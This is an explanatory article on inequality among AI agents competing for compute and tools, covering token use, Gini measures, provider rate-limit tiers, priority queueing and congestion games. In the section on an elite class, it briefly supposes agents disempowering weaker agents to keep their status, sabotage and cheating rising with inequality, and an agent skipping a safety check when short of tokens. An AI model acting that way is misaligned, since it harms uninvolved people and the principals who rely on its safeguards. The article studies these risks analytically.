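# Hierarchy and inequality among AI agents that compete for compute and tools

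## Agents, the resources they share, and how inequality is measured

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps. It calls a language model, carries out the actions specified in the reply (such as opening a file, running a test or searching the web), and calls the model again with the result. The model usually runs on a provider's hardware. The provider sells access and sets a rate limit, which caps how many requests an account may send, or how much text it may process, in a given time. Agents that draw on the same supply compete for it, even if nobody designed them to compete.

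*HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports a small case from real use. On 15 April 2026 the researchers launched eleven coding agents in parallel to write scripts demonstrating security flaws. All eleven ran the same software on one shared account key. Three stopped partway through when their connections failed, wasting the roughly 45,000 tokens each had already used (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit by which providers meter and charge for model use). The other eight finished because their requests happened to be spread out enough to avoid the bottleneck. The service had enough capacity for all eleven, and the paper estimates that all would have finished if they had been started five seconds apart.

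The three agents lost that day by chance. If the same three lost every day because the other eight had paid for priority, the right to go ahead of others who are waiting, the two groups would differ in rank. We therefore need to find out whether the rules of access sort agents into lasting ranks, and whether agents at the top and bottom then come to behave differently, perhaps more dangerously. Few studies have examined deployed agents directly, and most of the evidence comes from theory, simulations, and analogies with markets and computer networks.

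### What an agent uses up

*SMetric* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's session, which is its work on one task. A person types a task, and the model replies with reasoning and a next step. The agent carries out the step, adds the result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back, because the model keeps nothing between calls. Most of an agent's consumption is therefore re-reading. In the working logs used in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), stored context made up about 95% of all tokens and new output 0.36%, and the amount re-read at each turn grew about fivefold over a session. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the average coding agent uses about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

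Recomputing all that context at every turn would be slow, so the server stores the intermediate results in the memory of its graphics processors (GPUs). Wang and colleagues report that for one popular mid-sized model, these results take up about 32 gigabytes for a single request of 128,000 tokens. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), which draws on more than 121 million model calls at Microsoft, treats keeping every session in memory as a capacity problem for the entire pool of GPUs.

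One agent's use of a shared platform can slow another's. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examined a year of traffic on a commercial platform, 6.1 billion requests from 314,970 users. Once the load on a machine passed a certain level, the wait for the first word of a reply rose sharply, especially for long inputs, which are typical of agents. At busy times the platform also spread a heavy user's requests over many machines, each of which stored its own copy of that user's context. These copies took up memory that would have held other users' contexts. Users whose context has been discarded must wait while the system computes it again.

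Competition among agents matters more when the resource they share has less spare capacity. One measure of this is the scarcity ratio, C/N, which is the resource's capacity divided by the number of agents that want it. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) treats this ratio as the deciding factor in whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group. Agyemang and colleagues simulated uncoordinated agents sharing a mock server that accepted 50 requests a minute, and found an abrupt threshold between five agents, which all finished, and ten, which all failed.

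When ten agents together demand too much of a resource and all fail, they are not unequal. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) separates this collective over-demand from monopolization, in which some agents capture most of a scarce resource. An agent can also lack a tool that isn't scarce. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, describe websites that block agents or quietly degrade their access, often because the site's owner groups them with malicious bots.

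### Agent, fleet and principal

A claim that "agents are unequal" may be about individual running agents, each of which might exist for ten minutes. It may be about fleets, each made up of all the agents that one person or organisation runs. Or it may really be about those people and organisations, called principals, who the agents work for and who usually pay.

Computing time can be divided equally among agents but unequally among the people or firms that run them, or the reverse. If a firm runs nine agents, a freelancer runs one, and each agent gets ten hours, the agents have equal shares but the firm has ninety hours and the freelancer ten. If two firms have a hundred hours each, and each gives 91 hours to a lead agent and one hour to each of nine helpers, the firms are equal but their agents are very unequal. The number of agents a company runs can also be misleading, because a company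 that rents out agents may run thousands of them for thousands of customers.

Real traffic is unevenly distributed across both sessions and paying accounts. In two clusters that serve only coding agents, Wang and colleagues found that the top quarter of sessions used more than 80% of the tokens, which is inequality among running agents or something close to it. In *ServeGen*, Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 29 of the 2,412 paying clients of one of Alibaba's smaller models sent 90% of the requests. But a "client" in those records may be one person or a chatbot company that serves many people. Conversely, Nixon and colleagues suspect that some users spread their traffic over several accounts to stay under the platform's limits.

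About twenty years ago, network engineers argued over which entities should get a fair share of capacity. The internet's standard sharing rules divide capacity among flows, which are individual data streams. Briscoe (2006), in *Flow Rate Fairness*, objected that such rules "don't allocate it between the right entities", because fairness depends on the cost that each user's actions impose on others. Sergey Gorinsky, in a message that Wroclawski (2007) quotes in *why fair sharing?*, gave the practical reason that one application can appear as many flows, so fairness has to apply to the humans behind them. Likewise, if a provider gave every running AI agent an equal share, a principal could double its share by starting twice as many agents.

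### The Gini coefficient

The usual yardstick for unequal shares is the Gini coefficient, which Corrado Gini introduced in 1912, according to *Exploring the impact of multi-agent wealth exchange model on inequality reduction* (2025). It is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one party has everything. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025) gives the form that is easiest to compute by hand:

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

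Here $x_i$ is the amount agent *i* has, $n$ is the number of agents and $\bar{x}$ is the average. If four agents have 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours of computing time, the six pairs differ by 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 30 hours, which adds up to 100. The formula counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 200. The denominator is 2 × 16 × 25 = 800, and G = 0.25. If one agent has all 100 hours, three pairs differ by 100, the numerator is 600, and G = 0.75.

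| Hours held by the four agents | Gini coefficient |
| --- | --- |
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0 |
| 10, 20, 30, 40 | 0.25 |
| 0, 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0.75 |

With four agents, the Gini coefficient can't exceed 0.75, because its maximum is (n − 1)/n, so comparing a population of four with one of four thousand is slightly biased against the larger one. A more serious problem is that the third row of the table has the same Gini as the second, even though one of its agents is completely shut out. The coefficient also doesn't account for need. In the second row, every agent can finish a task that takes ten hours, but only half can finish one that takes 25. Anyone looking for monopolization should also count the agents that could not finish.

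The choice of unit, agents or principals, affects the Gini just as much. In the example of the firm and the freelancer, the Gini is 0 across agents and 0.4 across principals. In the example of the two firms and their lead agents, it is 0.81 across agents and 0 across principals.

The Gini coefficient for a single platform can change with what is counted. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied a real but tiny platform where 22 agent seats earn credits for contributing pieces of reasoning. They got a Gini of 0.58 from the platform's activity score, 0.75 from a plain count of contributions, and 0.63 after merging seats. The first author built the platform, and the data cover nine days. Some studies also reverse the scale. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), a set of simulated games among language models, reports equality as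 one minus the Gini, so a higher number means more equality.

### Unequal shares are not yet a hierarchy

A hierarchy is a lasting ranking in which higher-ranked agents get served first or control lower-ranked agents' access to resources. Shares can be unequal without a hierarchy. The sessions that Wang and colleagues measured may differ so much simply because some jobs are bigger than others, and heavy use by one agent does not prove that another went without. Even runs of the same job vary. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, the most expensive runs at a given problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

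Agents can also have equal computing time but unequal outcomes. Suppose two agents each end the day with 25 hours of computing time, but one always goes first. The Gini coefficient of their hours is 0, yet if they are racing for the same underpriced ticket, the one that goes first wins every time.

Persistence separates rank from luck, and economists who study incomes have good tools for measuring it. Fields (2009), in *Does Income Mobility Equalize Longer-term Incomes?*, quotes Milton Friedman's comparison of two societies with the same distribution of annual income. Friedman called the society where each family keeps its position plainly more unequal than the one where families change places from year to year. The same applies to the four agents. Their daily shares are always 10, 20, 30 and 40 hours, so the Gini is 0.25 every day. After four days, the Gini of their total hours is 0 if they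 rotate through the shares, since each has received 100 hours, but still 0.25 if they never rotate.

Shorrocks (1978), in *Income Stability in the United States*, turned this into a ratio, R, which is the inequality of the totals over the whole period divided by a weighted average of the inequality in each part of it. R is 0 for the agents that rotate and 1 for those that never do. With the Gini as the measure, R stays at 1 as long as nobody changes places, even if the gaps widen, which makes it a decent test for rank. For comparison, over nine years of earnings, R was 0.94 for American men who were in their forties in 1967 and 0.84 for men in their twenties. The traffic records that Nixon and colleagues released keep anonymized user identities and waiting times for a full year, so somebody could try a similar calculation on waiting times for accounts.

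An agent that runs for ten minutes can't hold a rank for a month, so a lasting rank has to attach to something that outlives the agent, such as an account, a fleet or a stored reputation. Stratification goes further than rank, in that the population settles into groups with unequal access and little movement between them. Providers already sort accounts into tiers, each with its own limits and prices. Whether a tier amounts to a stratum depends on how easily an account can leave it.

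### Agentic inequality

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) examines inequality from the principal's side. It uses the term "agentic inequality" for disparities in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no measurements of its own, and it sorts the differences into three categories.

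Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. Even where an agent is legal and on sale, a person may be unable to afford it or lack the skills to direct it. Quality covers the intelligence of the underlying model, speed, reliability, access to tools, and disposition (an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly at a help desk). The authors expect intelligence and tool access to matter most. Quantity is how many agents a principal can run at once. Several modest agents can sometimes beat one better agent, but the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly when they are all alike.

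Compute and priority belong under more than one of these headings, because they make agents faster, which is part of quality, and also allow more agents to run. Sharp and colleagues think agents differ in two ways from the technologies behind earlier divides. Running many agents is more like directing a workforce than owning a better tool, and agents bid and negotiate directly with each other for their principals.

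The same paper argues that agents could narrow gaps. If the price of running models keeps falling, a small firm could take on work that used to need a large staff. Consumer agents could compare prices and flag deceptive offers, and public agents could fill in the forms that keep poorer people from benefits they are owed. A cheap "good-enough" tier might serve for most purposes. Pattison and colleagues add that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants.

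The best evidence that AI agents could reduce inequality comes from studies in which AI tools helped less experienced workers most. Sharp and colleagues caution that this benefit may not last once agents run the whole process, because the workers in those studies were using the tools themselves. They guess that access to basic systems will be broad but that inequality will continue in the most valuable uses. This forecast seems reasonable, but they list the measurements needed to test it as future work.

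### The prediction of an elite class

Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) predict in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* that groups of cooperating agents will "naturally give rise to hierarchical structures", with a dominant elite above a working class. They expect the elite to disempower less privileged agents to preserve its status. Inequality among the models would then reinforce inequality among their users.

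It is a position paper, and the prediction rests on studies of human beings. For the passage on hierarchy, the authors cite a book about oligarchy in political parties and a text by the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, but no experiment with AI systems. They do cite one study of competing language models for a related claim, that winner-take-all contests widen the gap in rewards. In the appendix, they concede that mechanisms rooted in human behaviour "may not transfer directly to AI agents" and ask readers to treat the analogies as hypotheses to test.

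A human elite keeps its position because its members remember it, enjoy it and hope to pass it on. Most running agents have nothing comparable, so a theory of agent hierarchy needs another mechanism to explain why the same agents stay on top. The obvious candidates are payment, accumulated reputation and stored data.

Inequality among agents can matter even if agents have no interests of their own, partly because it affects their principals, the people they act for. Pattison and colleagues argue that a delegate only exercises an entitlement its principal already holds, so a site that turns away an authorized agent turns away a person. Sharp and colleagues point out that people with few alternatives are likely to rely on agents most, and that an interruption in service would harm them most.

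The other reason is that inequality may change how agents behave. Carichon and colleagues cite research on human organisations which found that sabotage and cheating become more common as the gap between winners and losers grows. Something similar could happen among agents even if they don't feel envy. An agent trained to finish its task has a reason to skip a safety check when it has few tokens left, and the resulting mistake may harm someone with no connection to the agent or its principal.

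## How rate limits, prices and permissions divide agents into tiers

Most agents reach a model through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Anthropic and OpenAI apply rate limits to a whole organisation, so a customer can't double its share by starting twice as many agents. Google applies them to each project, and one customer may own several, but a monthly spending cap covers the customer's whole billing account.

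### The token bucket

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* documentation page, as of 1 December 2026, the company enforces its limits with a rule called the token bucket. Each account has an allowance of tokens that refills at a steady rate *r* until it reaches a maximum of *B*. Each request deducts the tokens it uses, and the provider refuses the request if too few are left.

At the start of any period the bucket holds at most *B* tokens, and over a period of length *T* at most *rT* more drip in. The account can't spend what never arrived, so

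$$\text{use over time } T \;\le\; B + rT$$

The bucket's size limits how large a burst the account can send, and the refill rate limits its pace over longer periods. Ignoring the initial burst, a 300,000-token task takes 30 minutes for an agent whose account refills at 10,000 tokens a minute and three minutes for one whose account refills at 100,000. Starting with a full bucket that holds one minute's allowance saves each agent one minute. In an eight-hour day, the slower account can finish 16 such tasks and the faster one 160, even if both agents run the same model and are equally skilled.

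The pace also depends on which tokens the provider counts toward the limit. Anthropic does not normally count input that the server reads from its cache, the stored results of earlier processing. In its example, an account with a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute can process 10 million if 80% of its input comes from the cache. An agent that gets 95% of its input from the cache, roughly the share of stored context in the logs used in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, could process 40 million under the same limit. Two accounts in the same tier can therefore differ by a factor of ten or more in how much input they process, depending on how well their developers arrange the agents' context.

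An account's recent use also affects how quickly it can scale up. Anthropic limits an account's usage growth to a fixed step above its highest per-minute use in the recent past. An account that has been busy can therefore take on a large job at once, while a quiet account in the same tier has to build up to it. The advantage fades after a period of low use. OpenAI's *Rate limits* (version of 24 November 2026) gives a similar rule of thumb that traffic above 1 million input tokens a minute should grow by at most 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, an account needs more than two hours to get from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute.

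### Refusals and retries

The server answers a refused request with error code 429 and often the number of seconds to wait before trying again. If it gives no number, OpenAI recommends exponential backoff, in which the program waits longer after each failure, for example one second, then two, then four. The program should also add a small random delay so that programs refused at the same moment don't all retry at once.

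At OpenAI, failed requests count against the per-minute limit, so an agent that continuously resends a request uses up the allowance it is waiting for. Giving up on a call can also make the whole task fail, because an agent's task is a chain of calls. If each call has a 1% chance of failing for good, an agent that needs 100 calls in a row will finish only about 37% of the time.

When an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap at Anthropic, the API refuses all its requests, however infrequent, until the first day of the next month, unless the organisation gets a higher limit. The error type is the same as for an ordinary rate limit, but the response includes no waiting time. An agent that treats the two alike might keep retrying for weeks.

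### The providers' tiers

The table shows how accounts qualify for the three companies' paid tiers and what each tier gives them. The rate limits are for OpenAI's Astra, Sol and Terra models and for uncached input to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. For Google, the table gives the limit on spending in any ten minutes, which applies to some accounts depending on their billing history. Google's figures date from July 2026.

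| Tier | How an account qualifies | Monthly spending cap | Rate limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Build | $5 in total purchases | $500 | 1 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 in total purchases | $5,000 | 4 million tokens a minute |
| OpenAI Grow | $500 in total purchases | $200,000 | 40 million tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and standing | $500 | 500,000 tokens a minute |
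| Anthropic Build | Usage history and standing | $1,000 | 1.5 million tokens a minute |
| Anthropic Scale | Usage history and standing | $200,000 | 4 million tokens a minute |
| Google Tier 1 | An active billing account | $250 | $10 in ten minutes |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, plus 3 days | $2,000 | $200 in ten minutes |
| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, plus 30 days | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 in ten minutes |

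The permitted speed rises by a factor of 40 at OpenAI and eight at Anthropic from the lowest paid tier to the highest, while the monthly cap rises by a factor of 400 at both companies. Anthropic's *Pricing* (also 1 December) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens. At that price, a Start account that sent uncached input at full speed would spend $4 a minute and reach its monthly cap in about two hours, not counting the price of output. A Scale account would spend $32 a minute and reach its cap in about 104 hours.

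Still, these tiers are easy to climb. OpenAI upgrades customers automatically, and its highest self-service tier requires $500 in total purchases of credit, which the customer can spend on the models. For a business, the lower tiers are more like a probation period than a stratum in the sense defined earlier. But a student or a small charity might take years to spend $500, or might never need to.

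A new customer with plenty of money can also start in a low tier. Anthropic places some new organisations in an Evaluation tier, with limits below the standard ones, while they build up a history. It says it does this to prevent fraud. Google requires 30 days after the first payment for its top tier, so a new customer can't get there sooner by spending more. At OpenAI and Google, a customer qualifies by its total past spending, which can only go up, so an established customer could keep its tier through a year of low spending.

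The gap between OpenAI's top and bottom paid tiers has narrowed. Willison, in *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*, recorded that OpenAI had raised the lowest paid limit for GPT-5 from 30,000 tokens a minute to 500,000 and kept the top limit at 40 million. This cut the ratio between the two limits from about 1,333 to 80. The ratio is now 40 for OpenAI's newer models, and the spending required for the top tier has fallen from $1,000 to $500. Google also lowered its thresholds and made upgrades automatic in March 2026, as Stephen and Babar (2026) announced in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*. At the same time, it introduced the monthly caps for whole billing accounts.

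### How quotas changed during 2026

People who use agents through a monthly subscription have less predictable limits. Anthropic's subscribers have one allowance for each five-hour session and another for each week, and the company changed these allowances repeatedly during 2026.

In March, Anthropic made session allowances run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays for users of the free plan and the paid plans, Pro and Max. An Anthropic employee said that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before (PiunikaWeb, 2026). Subscribers to Pro, the cheaper paid plan, were affected most, while the figure for the most expensive plan was around 2%. This is a small example of a shortage that fell mainly on the lower tiers, though only the company can check the percentages.

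In May, Anthropic announced a deal with SpaceX for computing capacity and doubled the five-hour limits in Claude Code, its coding agent, for paid Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. It also ended Claude Code's reduction in limits at peak hours for Pro and Max, and raised API limits for its Opus models. On 13 May, it temporarily increased weekly limits by 50%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026), this increase excluded free accounts and Enterprise customers who pay by consumption.

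Anthropic next announced that from 14 September it would permanently raise the standard weekly limits by 25%, replacing the temporary 50% increase. For a standard limit of 100, the allowance would fall from 150 to 125, a cut of 17%, as Anthropic's own notice acknowledged. The blogger Reece (2026), who quotes the notice, had to read it several times before concluding that it was bad news. The cut was the same proportion on every eligible plan, so the ranking of subscribers did not change.

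On 30 October, EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* reported that Anthropic had removed the five-hour cap for verified accounts on its $200 plan. The cap stayed on the $100 plan and could still apply to recently created accounts on the $200 plan. The weekly allowances did not change. An agent on a verified $200 account could therefore use its week's allowance in one long run, while an agent on a cheaper plan still had to stop and wait when it reached the cap.

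Any plan that depends on a fixed quota is therefore fragile, especially if the principal has no contract. A principal whose agent needs 140 units a week could rely on it in August but not in late September, although neither the agent nor the task had changed.

### Why priority matters most when capacity is short

A rate limit caps how much an account can use, but the provider doesn't promise to deliver that much. Anthropic describes its limits as maximum allowed usage, "not guaranteed minimums", and Google gives a similar warning. If customers together ask for more than the servers can handle, an account well below its limit may still have to wait, depending on its priority.

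Google sells four classes of service, called standard, priority, flex and batch. According to Google's *Priority inference*, as of 31 October 2026, a priority request costs 75% to 100% more than a standard one and takes seconds, and Google never drops it to relieve an overloaded server. Flex and batch requests both cost half the standard price. Google aims to answer flex requests in one to 15 minutes but may drop them, and batch requests can take up to 24 hours. Each customer's priority traffic has a separate limit, by default 30% of the customer's standard rate limit. Google moves any excess to the standard class and charges the standard price for it.

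When Google launched its top service class, it restricted access to projects in Tiers 2 and 3 (Loher and Hassan Harrirou, 2026, *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*). Money alone wasn't enough for a customer in Tier 1, who would first have to spend more with Google and wait at least three days.

OpenAI renamed its equivalent from "priority processing" to Fast mode on 30 July 2026. It offers faster and steadier output "even during peak demand", according to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*. In September, OpenAI's *Pricing* listed a million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra at $20 in Fast mode, $10 as standard and $5 as flex or batch. Anthropic likewise charges double its standard price for a fast mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as quickly, and half for batch work.

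Anthropic also used to sell priority. According to its *Service tiers* (8 November 2026), requests in the Priority Tier go ahead of all others, but only customers with an existing commitment can still use it. Of the services described here, this tier comes closest to a closed upper class. It may not last long, because the longest commitment was 12 months and the tier doesn't cover several newer models, such as Opus 5.5.

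The benefit of going first depends on how busy the servers are. Queueing theory can calculate it exactly for a simple case, in which one machine handles requests one at a time and requests arrive at random. Upper-class requests go ahead of waiting lower-class requests but don't interrupt one that is already running. Let ρ be the load, the share of time the machine is busy, with ρ₁ coming from the upper class and ρ₂ from the lower. The average waits of the two classes are *W*₁ and *W*₂.

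A lower-class request first has to wait for everything that an upper-class request would have waited for, which takes *W*₁. It also waits for the lower-class requests ahead of it, which take ρ₂*W*₂, and for the upper-class requests that arrive later and overtake it, which take ρ₁*W*₂. Adding these up gives

$$W_2 = W_1 + \rho_2 W_2 + \rho_1 W_2 = W_1 + \rho W_2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{W_2}{W_1} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

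The lower class waits twice as long as the upper at 50% load and ten times as long at 90%. The split of traffic between the classes affects both waits but not their ratio. In the table, a third of the traffic is upper-class, and request lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute.

| Load | Upper-class wait | Lower-class wait | Wait with no priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
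| 50% | 0.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 90% | 1.3 minutes | 12.9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 1.5 minutes | 148 minutes | 99 minutes |

Priority is hardly worth paying for when a machine is at half load. When the machine is nearly full, the upper class barely notices the shortage, while the lower class waits for hours. Selling priority adds no capacity, so the waiting that the upper class avoids is shifted to the lower class. Some other rules, such as fair queueing, in which accounts take turns, keep the lower class from falling so far behind.

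These waits are theoretical. Real model servers process many requests together, and providers turn some away before the queue grows very long. In the textbook version with many identical machines, both waits are shorter but their ratio is the same. Google routes priority traffic to what it calls "high-criticality compute queues", which resembles the queueing model, but its customers' waits are unlikely to match the table.

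The lower tier can suit work that isn't urgent. An agent that sorts last month's invoices overnight can take the batch discount and lose nothing by waiting. The lower tier disadvantages agents with urgent work whose principals can't afford the upper tier, especially when those agents are competing with others for the same thing.

### Buying capacity in advance

Large customers can protect themselves from shortages by reserving capacity in advance. OpenAI began selling "Guaranteed Capacity" contracts in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that they last one, two or three years, with larger discounts for longer commitments, and that OpenAI would sell them until the current allocation ran out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected the world to be "capacity-constrained for some time". Eligible companies can ask for more than 1 billion tokens a minute, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will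 now let your company pay to ensure 'guaranteed capacity'*. That is 25 times the standard limit for Astra in OpenAI's highest self-service tier.

OpenAI's *Reserved Tier for API Customers* describes a second product, which is open only to Enterprise customers. The buyer reserves use of a given model, measured in dollars per minute, on top of its ordinary rate limits, and can draw on it when demand peaks. In OpenAI's example, a customer reserves $2 a minute and uses $2.75 in one minute, so it pays the usual price for the extra 75 cents. The $2 reservation covers up to $2,880 of use a day. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers something similar for Claude models. Its *Amazon Bedrock Reserved Tier available now for Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) explains that customers can reserve different numbers of input and output tokens per minute, which suits agents that read far more than they write.

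At the cheap end, cloud companies sell spot capacity, which consists of idle machines they can take back when a better-paying customer wants them. A small developer can use it if the agent saves its work often enough to resume after an interruption. Flex service is close to a spot market for model calls, because the customer pays half price and accepts delay and possible refusal. However, OpenAI and Google post a fixed price instead of letting it move with demand.

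Buyers can use a price index for rented GPUs to judge whether an offer is reasonable, and a futures contract that settles in cash could compensate a buyer whose rental costs went up. Neither moves a request forward in a queue or delivers a machine. Financial contracts on the price of compute would mostly help companies that already buy on a large scale, such as cloud providers and model developers. A freelancer with one agent has no practical use for a futures contract, but may benefit indirectly if the provider's costs become more stable.

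Providers buy computing capacity wholesale in very large deals, and when it is short they tighten the quotas on individual agents. Before its agreement with SpaceX, Anthropic had to ration its service with five-hour limits and peak-hour caps to avoid overwhelming its servers, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Its core services had recently been available about 99.1% of the time, which means almost 80 hours of downtime a year. Anthropic raised the limits on the day it announced the new capacity. This suggests that some of the inequality between tiers eases when capacity grows, as the queue formula would predict.

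### Tools and models that need permission

Agents usually differ in how many tokens they get, but they often either have access to a tool or don't. Some tools, though, have a simple price. Anthropic and OpenAI both charge $10 for 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens needed to read the results. OpenAI also rents small isolated computers on which agents can run code, at prices from 3 cents for a 20-minute session with one gigabyte of memory to $1.92 with 64 gigabytes. Few principals who can afford an agent would find these prices prohibitive.

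Other companies' websites and databases are harder to reach. Sharp and colleagues describe cloud providers, software platforms and banks as gatekeepers whose API terms and data rules can widen or narrow what agents can do. They also point out that the parts of an agent's quality do not necessarily improve together. For example, models could become cheap for everyone while the most useful tools remain closed to most agents.

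Pattison and colleagues describe websites that block agents. Suppose two agents are comparing fares, one with ten times as many tokens as the other, and the main booking site blocks both. The agent with more tokens can search more of the remaining sites, but it still can't see the fares on the blocked one. If the site admits one approved agent, that agent has an advantage that others can't match directly with any amount of compute. A site's owner could also replace the block with a fee for each visit.

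Customers also need permission to use some models. Anthropic's rate card lists Claude Mythos 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and marks it "limited availability". Claude Fable 5.1 has the same input price but is available from the Start tier upwards, so something other than price must restrict access to Mythos. OpenAI warns that reaching a given tier doesn't unlock every model, and that some have their own access requirements.

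Speed can be restricted in the same way. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* announced a service that runs one of the company's models up to 14 times as fast as standard processing. OpenAI opened the service to a select group of customers and said it would expand access as capacity grew. Other customers could sign up for news but couldn't pay more to get access.

### Who is excluded, and whether they can work their way in

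A price excludes principals who can't pay or whose task isn't worth the cost, regardless of who they are. They can gain access by saving, earning more from their agents, or waiting for the price to fall, and they may also manage with a cheaper model. But willingness to pay is a poor guide to need. A hospital charity's agent may lose to an advertising firm's agent because the firm has more money.

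A queue has no rule excluding anyone, but it shuts out agents whose deadlines come before their turn, and their number depends on the load. In the example above, an agent in the lower class with a two-hour deadline is safe at 90% load but will probably miss it at 99%. An agent whose task can wait will still get its turn. If the task can't wait, the principal has to pay for a higher class, provided the company will sell it.

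Providers use permissions to exclude customers based on their identity or record. A customer may be too new, unverified, in the wrong country, or not among those the company has chosen. Providers can have good reasons for this, since a stolen credit card can pay for many tokens and someone could use a strong model to do real damage. The main question for excluded customers is whether the conditions for access are public and achievable. Google's are both. A customer who has paid $1,000 and waited 30 days is normally upgraded automatically, although Google reserves the right to refuse in rare cases. With a limited preview, a customer can meet every stated condition and still have to wait for an invitation.

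Providers often combine rate limits, prices and permissions. When Google launched its priority service, a customer had to be in a high enough tier and pay more to get a better place in the queue. Such combinations are more likely to produce lasting ranks than any single rule, because a customer who can overcome one barrier may still fail at the next. Most ordinary API customers can leave the lower tiers quickly and cheaply. Access changes less easily at the top, where it depends on multi-year contracts, Enterprise status or the provider's approval, and an agent can't obtain any of these by doing its task well.

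## Crowding when many agents choose the same resource

Providers create tiers on purpose, but agents with the same rights can also get in each other's way by choosing the same tool or server at the same time. Economists and computer scientists study this as a congestion game, in which each player chooses one or more resources, and how well a resource serves each player depends on how many chose it. The standard example is drivers choosing between roads. An agent choosing between its own slow search tool and a fast shared one is in a similar position.

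In the simplest version of the game, crowding makes agents more equal, because a faster resource attracts users until it is no faster than the others. Lasting differences need some other cause, such as a fixed number of places or a rule that keeps some agents out.

### Why the agents settle down

An arrangement is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent could shorten its wait by switching while the others stay where they are. In some games, the only equilibria require players to choose at random. But Rosenthal (1973), in *A class of games possessing pure-strategy Nash equilibria*, proved that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium in which each player chooses without randomizing.

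The proof relies on a number called the potential, which falls whenever an agent makes a move that shortens its own wait. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, states the potential for payoffs, but it works the same way for waiting times. If $n_k$ agents use tool $k$, and $c_k(m)$ is the wait when $m$ agents use it, the potential is

$$\Phi = \sum_k \sum_{m=1}^{n_k} c_k(m)$$

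For a tool with three users, this means adding the wait with one user, the wait with two and the wait with three. Now suppose one agent moves from tool *j* to tool *k*. The sum for *j* loses its last term, which was the agent's old wait. The sum for *k* gains a term, which is the agent's new wait. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as the mover's own wait:

$$\Delta\Phi = c_k(n_k+1) - c_j(n_j)$$

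If agents move only when they gain, every move lowers the potential. There are finitely many ways to distribute the agents over the tools, so the moves must end. At that point no agent can gain by moving, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

The argument assumes that agents move one at a time. If software agents all react to the same status page at the same moment, they could keep switching back and forth between the two tools without settling.

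### Ten agents and a shared tool

Suppose ten agents each need to run one search. Each agent has a private tool that takes 10 seconds. They also share a tool that takes as many seconds as it has users, so one agent alone would wait 1 second and ten agents would each wait 10 seconds.

| Agents on the shared tool | Wait on the shared tool | Wait on a private tool | Total wait | Potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
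| 0 | – | 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 100 |
| 5 | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | 75 seconds | 65 |
| 7 | 7 seconds | 10 seconds | 79 seconds | 58 |
| 9 | 9 seconds | 10 seconds | 91 seconds | 55 |
| 10 | 10 seconds | – | 100 seconds | 55 |

When five agents are using the shared tool, one of the other five can cut its wait from 10 seconds to 6 by joining them, so it does. This saves it 4 seconds but adds a second to the wait of each of the five agents already there, so the group's total wait rises by one second. The next three agents to move save 3, 2 and 1 seconds, while the total wait climbs to 91 seconds. The last agent gains and loses nothing by moving. If it moves too, all ten wait 10 seconds and the total is 100, the same as if the shared tool didn't exist.

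The price of anarchy is the total wait in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total. Here it is 100/75, or 4/3. Theorists have proved that if waits rise in a straight line with the number of users and every player adds the same load, this ratio can't exceed 2.5. It can be much higher when waits rise more steeply. For example, if the shared tool took *n*²/10 seconds for *n* users, the best split would put six agents on it for 3.6 seconds each. The total wait for all agents would be 61.6 seconds, and the price of anarchy would be about 1.6.

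In the worst equilibrium, all ten agents have the same long wait. In the best split, half of them wait twice as long as the rest, and the Gini coefficient of the waiting times is about 0.17. With these two tools, waits are equal only if all ten agents use the shared tool or none do, and the total wait is 100 seconds either way. Crowding alone can therefore slow all agents equally, and a faster result may require inequality.

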